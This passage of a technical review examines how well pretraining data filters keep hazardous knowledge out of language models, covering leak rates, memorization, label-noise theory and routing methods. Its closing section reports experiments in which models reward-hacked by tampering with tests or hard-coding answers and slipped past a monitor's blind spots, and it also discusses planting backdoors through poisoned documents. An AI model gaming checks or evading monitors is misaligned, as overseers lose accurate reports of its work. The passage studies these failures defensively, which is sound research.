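| Fill in a personal detail, given most of the biography | Wei and colleagues | 8 billion | 16 | Nearly 100% correct |
| Match a personality to a username, from chats that only hint at it | Wei and colleagues | 8 billion | 64 | 34% correct (chance is 10%) |
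| Continue a book passage exactly for 8,000 tokens | Xu and colleagues | 8 billion | 128 | 248 of 500 passages |
| Continue a book passage exactly for 8,000 tokens | Xu and colleagues | 3 billion | 128 | 3 of 500 passages |

If a filter with recall r misses documents at random, a fact stated in m documents reaches the model about m(1 − r) times. At 98% recall, a fact would have to appear in about 50 documents to get through once and in about 800 to get through 16 times. Few closely held technical details appear in 800 documents. However, repeating the filtered corpus during training multiplies the exposures, and a single exposure was enough to affect answers to some test questions.

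That last effect was shallow. Memorizing some test questions hardly helped the models answer new questions of the same kind. In one test, models did worse on questions they had seen in a different format than on questions they had never seen. Xu and colleagues' models likewise recited a passage best when the prompt started at the passage's first word, and much less well when the prompt started a little further in.

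A model seems to need varied training data to learn a fact in a way it can use. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on new facts. Repeating one statement taught the model to recite the fact but not to apply it or combine it with others. Eight times as much training didn't help, but using 24 differently worded prompts did. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) found the same pattern when training models to name the right web page for a search query. More repetition improved recall of the queries in the training data, but only a wider range of queries about a page helped with new queries.

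This complicates the comparison between leaked and poisoned text. A model sees a fact from missed research papers only a few times, but each time is in a new context, and the model probably learns more from that than from another copy.

How much a model retains also depends on when it sees the leaked data. When Wei and colleagues inserted their text only in the first quarter of training, the final 1-billion-parameter model had forgotten it. When they inserted it only in the last quarter, the model remembered more than if they had spread it throughout training. Rathi and Radford's delayed filter seems to contradict this, because letting medical text through for the first 40% of training undid most of the filter's benefit. The most likely reason is that they let through billions of tokens on an entire subject, and general familiarity with medicine would be harder to lose than a few planted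 passages.

### Removing the text behind a fact

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues ran the reverse experiment in *Under the Influence* (November 2026) to test influence functions, which estimate how a model's prediction would change if a given training example were absent. They trained pairs of small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, one on all the data and the other on a filtered copy. The filter removed every sentence that named both halves of a fact the first model had learned, such as Warsaw and Poland. It also removed sentences that named only one half, unless that name was very common.

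The models were tested on facts whose two halves appeared together at least ten times in the full corpus. Accuracy fell from 18.8% to 15.1% on a general corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% on Wikipedia. A model's knowledge of a fact seems to depend very little on the text that states it.

The totals hide many changes in individual answers, though. On the general corpus, the full model got about 113 of the 601 facts right, and the filtered model got 52 of those wrong, nearly half. It also got about 30 others right that the full model had missed. The researchers suggest that deleting "Warsaw", for example, removed a wrong answer that the model might otherwise have given to questions about other capitals. On Wikipedia, the filtered model missed 261 of the about 660 facts that the full model had got right, and got about 160 others right that the full model had missed. Some of these changes are probably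 due to chance, since each comparison uses a single pair of models trained on their text in different orders. The removal was therefore much more effective than a drop of three or four points suggests, but the filtered model still got more than half of the facts right that the full model had.

A fact could survive in several ways. The filter kept most sentences about very common names such as France, and it could miss unusual spellings. The test was multiple choice, so a model could sometimes guess the answer from a name alone. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) had earlier found that models could recall some facts whose two halves never appeared together in the training text. They attributed this to a general preference for certain answers and to learning from related facts.

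The influence estimates are consistent with this. For the Wikipedia model, only 19% of the ten most influential sentences per question named both halves of the fact, while 66% named just one. If those estimates are right, a classifier that looks for statements of a hazardous fact will miss much of the text that helps a model guess it. However, sentences that name one half are far more common overall, and influence functions are only approximate.

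Models relied more on direct examples to learn grammar. Words such as "anymore" normally need a negative context, as in "I'm not playing anymore". Removing training sentences that showed this pattern cut accuracy from 86% to 54%, where chance is 50%. The drop grew with training, from 16 points at 68 million tokens to 32 points at 5.6 billion.

### Facts, procedures and skills

A developer who withholds hazardous text may be worried about the model learning an isolated fact (such as which mutation makes a virus more infectious), a procedure with many steps, or a general skill (such as planning experiments). How much the model learns as more of that text leaks into training differs in each case.

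A model can learn an isolated fact from one informative document if it sees the document often enough or late enough in training. Most facts still stay out of the model, so the risk depends on whether the few it learns are dangerous.

A procedure is harder to learn from scraps. Suppose it has k essential steps that the model can't work out for itself, and that the model recalls each one independently with probability q. It recalls the whole procedure with probability

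P = qᵏ.

With ten steps, a model that recalls each step half the time gets the whole procedure right about once in a thousand tries. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60%. The leak therefore appears harmless over most of the range of per-step recall, then quickly becomes serious as recall approaches 100%. In practice the steps aren't independent, because one leaked protocol may contain all ten. A capable model can also fill in routine steps from general laboratory knowledge, which leaves fewer steps to learn from the leak. A wrong step is also less likely to ruin the attempt if the user can check intermediate results.

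A model builds a general skill from many different texts, so the total amount of leaked text matters more than the number of copies, and it hardly matters which texts leak. GPT-2 saw 10 megabytes of French in training and learned the language poorly. Rathi and Radford's largest model probably saw hundreds of millions of stray medical tokens and still scored near chance on medical exams. Because the skill grows gradually, there may be no threshold below which a leak teaches nothing.

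The proxy experiments cover these cases unevenly. Loss on Spanish stories or medical papers mostly measures general skill at predicting a certain kind of prose, while medical exams and WMDP mostly test separate facts. In the poisoning experiments, the model learns a single response to a trigger, and in the chess experiments, a single rule. None of them tests whether a model can complete a long laboratory procedure. The Rust test comes closest, and in it working code came back much later than vocabulary. Loss is also an unreliable measure of factual knowledge, because a model can have poor average loss on a subject and still know the one fact that matters.

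### Why the scaling results seem to disagree

Filtering does more damage to larger models, but they can also relearn the filtered subject from a smaller share of their training data. The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stays about the same as models grow. These findings come from different measurements, so they need not conflict.

| Study | What grew | Measure | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
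| Rathi and Radford, filtering | Model and corpus | Medical loss, relative to an unfiltered model of the same size | Larger deficit |
| Rathi and Radford, fine-tuning | Model and corpus | Fine-tuning needed to catch up, as a share of pretraining | Smaller share |
| Souly and colleagues | Model and corpus | Number of documents that plant one triggered response | Flat |
| Wei and colleagues | Corpus only | Recall of text inserted a fixed number of times | Weaker recall |
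| Wei and colleagues | Model only | Recall of text inserted a fixed number of times | Stronger recall |
| Briakou and colleagues | Model only | Translation after removal of detected foreign text | Larger model keeps more |

The second row is less alarming than it looks, because pretraining gets longer as models grow. From Glarou and Jaggi's smallest document-filtered model to their largest, the absolute amount of text fell by less than a quarter, while its share of pretraining fell about twelvefold, if the training text grew in proportion to model size. The absolute amount is the figure to use for a developer who wants to know how much text an attacker must find.

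The first row concerns a comparison with an unfiltered model, which also improves with size. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, offer a formula that helps to separate relative from absolute effects. They asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked nearly 9,000 of the answers. For the 16 models in their main analysis, which had between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, accuracy roughly followed

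quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, α, β and γ are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. These two variables explained 60% of the variation. Near the middle of the curve, a tenfold larger literature added about 8 points. A tenfold larger model added about 22 in the Llama family.

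A filter that removes 90% of a subject may lower a model's score by more than 8 points, because S counts the works on a topic, not how often a model saw each one, and a model asked about a big topic can choose the most famous papers. If hazardous knowledge follows a curve of the same shape, and a filter multiplies S by a fixed residual share f, then the sum inside the brackets falls by β log₁₀(1/f) at every model size, so the filter divides the odds of a correct answer by a constant.

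Suppose filtering divides a model's odds of answering a hazardous question by four. If a small unfiltered model answers 50% of hazardous questions, its filtered counterpart answers 20%. If a larger unfiltered model answers 90%, its filtered counterpart answers 69%. Rathi and Radford found that filtering becomes more effective with scale, so suppose it divides the larger model's odds by nine instead. The larger filtered model still answers 50%, compared with 20% for the smaller one. Filtered models can therefore become more dangerous with scale even as they fall further behind unfiltered models of the same size.

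Souly and colleagues enlarged model and corpus together, and suggested that the number of poisoned documents needed stays flat because the effects of a larger model and a larger corpus cancel out. Wei and colleagues varied the two separately and found both effects, which supports this explanation. An 8-billion-parameter model remembered planted text less well after 500 billion tokens than after 100 billion, and at 500 billion tokens it remembered more than a 1-billion-parameter model did.

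### Where the conflict is real

Two results still disagree after the measures are made comparable. Souly and colleagues doubled the amount of clean text for a given model and saw little change in their backdoor. Wei and colleagues increased it fivefold and found weaker memorization of nearly everything they had planted. The extra web text didn't contradict the planted biographies or book passages, so the most natural explanation is that the model forgets more of each exposure when more text comes before the next one. A trigger that appears in no other text may be less prone to this forgetting.

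Leaked research papers have no trigger, so they probably behave more like the biographies, and unrelated text would dilute them. This is only partly reassuring for a developer, because the leak grows with the corpus unless the supply of hazardous text runs out. Larger corpora are also usually used to train larger models, which retain more from each exposure.

The PaLM experiment conflicts with the filtering results more directly. Removing detected foreign-language text lowered the small model's translation score by 91% and the larger model's by 28%. The filter's relative effect therefore shrank with model size, whereas it grew in Rathi and Radford's experiments and several others.

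Part of the difference may come from the study's design. Briakou and colleagues gave both models the same amount of text, so the smaller one had about 105 tokens per parameter and the larger one only 13. Unlike loss, BLEU stays near zero until a model can produce roughly the right words, and then it can rise quickly. A skill that depends heavily on retained English also favors a large model.

None of these differences rules out Rathi and Radford's suggestion that sufficiently capable models could learn a dangerous skill from the few samples a filter misses. The PaLM result is the closest thing to an example, though we can't tell how much the model learned from missed text and how much the rest of the corpus helped. A clearer test would repeat Wei and colleagues' grid of model and corpus sizes, leak measured amounts of papers on a proxy subject into the training data, and score every model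 on the same practical tasks instead of comparing it with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

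## Random errors, shared blind spots and what noise-robust learning can fix

Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random, and Shilov and colleagues left a random sample of Spanish stories unlabeled. Real classifiers also make mistakes that follow a pattern, such as missing every hazardous document in one language. Researchers have studied how to learn from wrong labels since the 1980s and found that random mistakes do surprisingly little harm to a classifier trained on them, but that no training method can reliably correct a consistent mistake using the faulty labels alone.

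### Training a classifier on wrong labels

A filter's classifier learns from examples that are usually labeled by a language model or another fallible source. In the simplest useful model of labeling errors, every hazardous document has the same chance m of being labeled "harmless", and every harmless document has the same chance φ of being labeled "hazardous". Researchers call this class-conditional noise. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) showed how to learn from such labels almost as if they were correct, provided that m and φ are known and add up to less than one.

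Their method changes the loss. For a given document, let ℓ(hazardous) be the classifier's loss if the label is "hazardous", and ℓ(harmless) its loss if the label is "harmless". The corrected losses are

labeled hazardous: [(1 − φ) ℓ(hazardous) − m ℓ(harmless)] / (1 − m − φ)

labeled harmless: [(1 − m) ℓ(harmless) − φ ℓ(hazardous)] / (1 − m − φ).

Suppose m is 20%, φ is 10%, and the classifier gives a document a 74% chance of being hazardous. The ordinary losses are 0.30 for the label "hazardous" and 1.35 for "harmless", and the corrected losses are 0 and 1.5. If the document really is hazardous, it carries the label "hazardous" 80% of the time, so the corrected loss averages 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30. If it is harmless, the average is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. Both averages equal the ordinary loss under the correct label.

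With enough data, a classifier trained this way approaches the best performance that correct labels would allow. It needs more data as m + φ gets closer to one. In a synthetic test, Natarajan and colleagues got over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels flipped.

They also proved that class-conditional noise only shifts the threshold. If η is the true probability that a document is hazardous, the probability that its label says so is

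η̃ = φ + (1 − m − φ)η.

This rises with η, so the noise doesn't change which documents rank as most hazardous. If 0.1% of documents are hazardous, and the labels miss 2% of these and wrongly flag 1% of the rest, about nine in ten "hazardous" labels are wrong. Yet a classifier that learned the label probabilities exactly would score a clearly harmless document at 1% and a clearly hazardous one at 98%, so any threshold in between would separate them. This may partly explain why Rathi and Radford's token classifiers outperformed the weak classifiers that labeled their training data.

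*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extended the correction to many classes and added one that changes the classifier's prediction instead of its loss. If the classifier gives a document a 90% probability of being hazardous, then with the error rates above, the predicted probability of the label "hazardous" is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73%. Training compares this 73% with the actual label. This "forward" correction worked better than the other in the paper's experiments.

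Patrini and colleagues also estimated the error rates without any correct labels. If some documents are certainly hazardous, a model trained on the noisy labels should label them "hazardous" with probability 1 − m, where m is the miss rate. They found that this estimate was the weak point of the procedure. For a filter, the estimated miss rate could be much too low, because labelers are probably least likely to miss the most blatant documents.

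Neural networks can often learn from randomly mislabeled data without any correction. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained a network to recognize handwritten digits using 100 random labels for each correct one, and it still reached 91% accuracy. Since a random label is right a tenth of the time, the correct digit got about 11 of every 101 labels and each wrong digit about 10. The wrong labels were spread about evenly across the other digits, so their effects roughly canceled out, leaving a weak signal in favor of the right answer.

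The network needed more correct examples as noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy on digits, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. It also tolerated errors that favored one particular wrong digit, as long as the correct digit remained the most common label by at least a small margin. Priebe, Huang and colleagues later proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) that certain networks can tolerate uniformly random errors in up to (K − 1)/K of the labels, where K is the number of classes. For a classifier with two classes, hazardous and harmless, that limit is 50%.

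### Finding the wrong labels

A developer can also look for label errors and remove them before training. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) train a model on part of the data and use it to predict the labels of the rest, so that the predictions cover only examples it was not trained on. They then average the model's predicted probability of "hazardous" over the documents with that label, do the same for "harmless", and use the two averages as thresholds. The method works for any number of classes.

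Suppose documents labeled "hazardous" get an average hazard probability of 0.6. A document labeled "harmless" that gets 0.7 then counts as a probable miss. Counting such disagreements in both directions gives an estimate of both error rates. The developer removes the suspect examples, gives the rest more weight to compensate, and trains a new classifier. Using each class's average as its threshold adjusts for a model that tends to be overconfident or underconfident about one class, which helps when one class is much rarer than the other. Applied to ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, the method estimated that 645 missile images carried the broader label "projectile".

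This could help a developer clean up the labels used to train a filter. But Northcutt and colleagues also assume that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. If every hazardous document in Portuguese is labeled "harmless", the model that checks the labels will learn to classify Portuguese documents as harmless. Its predictions will match the wrong labels, so the method won't remove those documents.

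### Errors that depend on content

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measure how much the noisy labels reveal about a particular kind of document. With two classes, their measure is

signal = max{(η̃ − ½) / (η − ½), 0}.

For documents that are certainly hazardous, η is 1. The signal is 0.96 if 98% of them are labeled correctly, 0.2 if 60% are, and zero if fewer than half are. Under the bounds that Zhu and colleagues derive, the classifier needs about 23 times as much data at 60% as at 98% to learn equally well.

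More data doesn't help where the signal is zero. If documents with zero signal make up a share ε of the data, then in the worst case any method that sees only the noisy labels has an error rate at least ε/2 above the best possible one. With plenty of data, training as if all the labels were correct gives an error rate at most about ε above the best possible one, so a cleverer method can't improve on it much. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) comes to a similar conclusion.

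In the Portuguese example, the developer would see the same labels if Portuguese documents really were harmless. No calculation on those labels can distinguish the two situations, so the developer needs another source of information, such as an expert who reads some of the Portuguese documents.

A low threshold can catch some of the hazardous documents that these bounds count as missed, because the bounds apply to a classifier that minimizes total errors and weighs both kinds equally. Suppose the labels flag 30% of hazardous forum posts and 1% of harmless ones. A good classifier would score the hazardous posts at about 0.3 and the harmless ones at about 0.01, so a threshold of 0.1 would catch all the hazardous posts. But no threshold can separate hazardous text from harmless text if the labels flag both at the same low rate.

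The classifier's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either. If the classifier misses a kind of text that makes up 0.002% of a corpus, its error rate rises by at most 0.002 percentage points, even if that text contains everything a model would need to learn one dangerous technique.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) report in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* that existing noise-robust methods work less well when errors depend on content. They also found that a network is less robust if its design makes the pattern of errors easy to learn. This is a problem for text filters, because a language model can very easily learn a rule such as "text in this language is harmless". However, a network trained on wrong labels often still had useful internal features, and a simple classifier trained on those features with a small set of correct labels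 could make good predictions. A few hundred expert labels from a neglected language might therefore repair much of the damage, if the developer knows that the language has been neglected.

### A leaked document is a correct lesson

These methods help a developer train a better classifier, but they don't protect the language model from the text that the classifier still misses. In Rolnick and colleagues' experiments, correct labels on similar images outweighed the wrong ones. A language model is trained on the text that passes the filter, not on the filter's labels. If the filter misses a protocol for growing a virus, the model trains on a correct example of that protocol, and adding harmless text does not offset it.

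The word "robust" can therefore be misleading. A classifier trained on labels with 10% random errors may make far fewer errors itself, so less hazardous text goes unlabeled. But if the classifier misses 10% of the hazardous text in a corpus, a language model trained on that corpus can still learn from that 10%, even if the misses are random.

Minchev, Dimitrov and Konstantinov (2025), in *LARP*, study the filter instead of the learner, which is closer to the pretraining problem. They consider someone who filters a public dataset once, after which many people train different models on it. If S is the contaminated dataset, F the filter, l a training method and R the error of the resulting model, the aim is to choose F to minimize

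max over l of R(l(F(S))),

which is the error of the worst model. A shared filter usually suits each method less well than a filter made for that method alone. Minchev and colleagues call the average loss from this the price of LARP (learner-agnostic robust prefiltering), and they measured it on tables of data and on photographs, with added label noise. They also proved that there are cases in which one of the methods could do very well but no single filter protects them all.

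Publishers of open pretraining corpora face a similar problem. Models trained on a corpus will differ in size and in how much they learn from the same leak, so the filter has to be strict enough for the most capable of them. But LARP's guarantees cover model accuracy when some of the data is bad. A version for hazardous text would have to limit what the worst-case model can do, and the existing guarantees don't extend to that.

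### A weight that would cancel random misses

Natarajan and colleagues' correction can, on paper, also be applied to the language model itself. Suppose that all the hazardous text in a corpus would together contribute a gradient G at some point in training. If the classifier misses a random share m of it, the leaked text contributes mG on average and the flagged text (1 − m)G. Giving the flagged text a weight w makes the total

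[m + w(1 − m)] G,

which is zero when

w = −m / (1 − m).

The weight on flagged text is about −0.02 at a miss rate of 2%, −0.11 at 10% and −1 at 50%. A filter gives flagged text a weight of zero, which leaves the leak in place. This correction would train the model against the flagged text just enough to offset the leak.

The corrected loss leads to the same weight. The aim is for the model to learn only from harmless documents, so ℓ(hazardous) is zero and ℓ(harmless) is the language model's ordinary loss. Flagged text then gets −m/(1 − m) times the weight of unflagged text, whatever the false-positive rate. Harmless text keeps an average weight of exactly one, as long as false positives are random too.

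In the earlier trillion-token example, the filter caught 980 million hazardous tokens and leaked 20 million. Training on the caught tokens with a weight of −0.0204 offsets 20 million tokens' worth of learning. The filter also flagged 1.25 billion harmless tokens, which would get the same weight. That is equivalent to training against about 26 million tokens of harmless text. This is a tiny part of the corpus, but false alarms aren't really random, so much of the text would come from neighboring subjects such as ordinary biology.

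This algebra has not been tested as a method for pretraining, and it depends mainly on leaked text resembling flagged text. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) describes the usual form of this assumption, that the labeled examples are a random sample of their class. But *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) points out that labeled examples are often easier to obtain or more obvious. A hazard classifier likewise flags obvious text and misses disguised or unusual text. Even when misses are random, the cancellation holds only on average. If a leaked paper contains a fact that appears in no flagged paper, nothing in the flagged text specifically counteracts it.

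The developer also has to know the miss rate, which is hard to measure. If the true rate is 5% and the developer sets the weight for 2%, the model still learns from the equivalent of about 3% of the hazardous text. If the true rate is 1%, the correction overshoots, and the model trains against the equivalent of 1% of that text. A developer might not mind overshooting, because DETER deliberately trains against flagged text to make knowledge harder to restore.

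Natarajan and colleagues' result also assumes a bounded loss, but a language model's loss has no upper limit. A model could keep lowering the total by making flagged text ever less likely, without getting better at anything. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) notes a related problem in classifiers trained with similar subtractions, whose estimated error can fall far below zero even though a true error can't. The usual remedy, from *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (2017), is to stop the estimate from going negative.

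Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Positive-Unlabeled Diffusion Models for Preventing Sensitive Data Generation*, tested the same kind of subtraction on image generators. Their training sets contained ten wanted images for every unwanted one, all unlabeled, plus a small labeled set of unwanted images. They estimated the loss on wanted images as

loss on unlabeled images − β × loss on labeled unwanted images,

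where β is the assumed share of unwanted images in the unlabeled set. They stopped this estimate from falling below zero, and added a separate bounded term that pushed the model away from unwanted images.

The table shows the share of generated images that a classifier judged to be of the wanted kind. The middle method also trained against the labeled images but treated all the unlabeled ones as wanted.

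| Wanted images | Ordinary training | Training against labeled images | With the subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even digits | 90.4% | 90.8% | 97.8% |
| Vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 76.2% | 76.0% | 84.2% |
| Vehicles (STL-10) | 82.4% | 82.2% | 94.4% |
| Male faces (fine-tuned model) | 86.6% | 86.8% | 97.3% |

Training against the labeled images barely helped until the method also accounted for the unwanted images hidden in the unlabeled set. Image quality got worse in some tests, including the one with even digits. The best value of β was sometimes well above the true share of unwanted images in the unlabeled set, so knowing that share wasn't always enough to choose the best β. The tests also met the main assumption by design, because the labeled and hidden images came from the same categories. They measured what a model tends to generate, which may change even if the model can still produce the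 unwanted images.

### Two filters with the same recall

Suppose the 1 billion hazardous tokens in the example corpus consist of 980 million about viruses and 20 million about toxins. One filter misses 2% of the hazardous text at random. Another catches everything about viruses but nothing about toxins, perhaps because the people who wrote its labeling rules didn't think of toxins.

| | Random misses | Blind spot |
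|---|---|---|
| Overall recall | 98% | 98% |
| Virus tokens leaked | 19.6 million | 0 |
| Toxin tokens leaked | 0.4 million | 20 million |
| Residual share, viruses | 2% | 0% |
| Residual share, toxins | 2% | 100% |

Both filters leak 20 million tokens, so a test of overall recall can't distinguish them. But the model trained with the second filter learns about toxins as if there were no filter. Marosi and Antal's formula, with their smaller chess value for corpus support, shows how large the difference could be. Compared with a perfect filter, the first filter's random misses multiply the odds of success in each subfield by 2.3. The second filter's blind spot multiplies the odds for toxins by 68 and leaves those for viruses unchanged.

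A blind spot also removes the protection that comes from facts being rare. A fact stated in 50 toxin documents would reach the model about once if misses were random, but all 50 times under the blind spot.

The corrected weight would not help here. A developer who measured a 2% miss rate would train against the virus text with a weight of −0.02, offsetting 20 million tokens. The totals would cancel, but the model would still learn everything about the leaked subject, because the negative weight would apply only to the virus text, which hadn't leaked.

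The second filter is better for viruses, and it might be better overall if an attacker needed both skills. But for a developer who wants to prevent every dangerous skill, the lowest recall across subfields, languages and formats is what matters. The developer can measure this with fairly little effort by planting documents. If a filter catches all of 300 planted documents of one kind, its miss rate on similar text is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Testing 20 kinds would take 6,000 documents and would only cover the kinds the developer thinks to test.

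### Routing with a monitor that has blind spots

When some Spanish text is unlabeled at random, absorption moves much of its effect into the removable part of a routed model. It is harder to say whether this also works for a kind of text that the classifier never flags. In October 2026, Ward and colleagues tested a similar case in reinforcement learning, where a model tries a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. Their models could earn the reward by cheating, and a monitor flagged some kinds of cheating but never flagged others.

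They froze each model, added two small sets of new weights, and routed updates from flagged attempts into the set they would later delete. In most experiments, they also trained the retained set on its own from time to time.

In their main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model received arithmetic puzzles along with the code that tested its answers. The model could cheat by making the test accept anything, by removing the rule that it must use each number once, or by substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor caught only the first method. When the researchers penalized flagged attempts, the model stopped making the test accept anything and instead learned to remove the rule, which it did on about 26% of attempts. With routing, it cheated on 1.6% of attempts after the deletion, down from 4.7% at the start, and it was also better at solving puzzles honestly.

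This result is weak evidence about pretraining, because the unflagged kinds of cheating never took hold while the routed model was training. The model was already earning rewards from the kind that the monitor caught, so it had little incentive to try others. A language model in pretraining doesn't choose its text, so it trains on every hazardous document that the filter misses.

Experiments with a 135-million-parameter model in six simple tasks are more relevant. In one task, the model answered questions about objects and got extra reward for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed", but the monitor didn't flag "indeed". Penalizing or filtering out flagged answers taught the models to cheat almost exclusively in unflagged ways. Routing removed most cheating of both kinds, including in some tasks where the model kept producing unflagged cheats throughout training. The removable weights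 must therefore have learned something from flagged cheating that also covered some of the unflagged cheating.

The method didn't always work. When Ward and colleagues swapped the flagged and unflagged forms in an addition task, the routed model still cheated about 60% of the time after the deletion. The same swap did little harm in two other tasks, where the monitor still caught a substantial share of the cheating. The method fails when what the removable weights learn from flagged examples doesn't carry over to the unflagged ones, and the researchers have no way to predict when that will happen.

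Tests of the 8-billion-parameter model on other programming tasks showed a similar limit. Before the deletion, the trained model often hard-coded the expected answers, a cheat it had never practiced, and the deletion reduced this to about the original model's level. But in four of five variants with less familiar prompts, the trained model cheated hardly more than the original, so what it had learned about cheating didn't carry over.

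The largest experiment fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on records of programming work, half of which involved cheating. Its data was fixed, as in pretraining, but its label errors were random because the researchers labeled a random 20% of the cheating records. When prompted to cheat, the routed model never did, whereas a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated about 30% of the time. Each method had only one training run.

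That experiment also happened to include the corrected weight. With 80% of the cheating unlabeled, −m/(1 − m) is −4, and one model in the main comparison was trained with a weight of −4 on the labeled records. It cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks when the prompt didn't ask for cheating, but so did the model with no extra training, so the result is weak evidence for the formula.

Ward and colleagues don't know how much of routing's success comes from absorption. In exploratory tests, they didn't find the clear separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues had reported. Different kinds of cheating may also have more in common than different kinds of hazardous knowledge. A model could learn a general tendency to cheat from one example, but learning about viruses doesn't teach it which toxins are stable in air. Basic laboratory methods used in both subfields might be absorbed, but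 facts found only in the toxin documents would still update the retained weights.

The monitor's blind spot can also mislead a developer who is choosing between finished models. Ward and colleagues identified the unrouted model in their arithmetic experiment that a developer would have chosen from the rewards and the monitor's reports alone. That model showed no cheating that the monitor could detect, but it cheated on 28% of its attempts.
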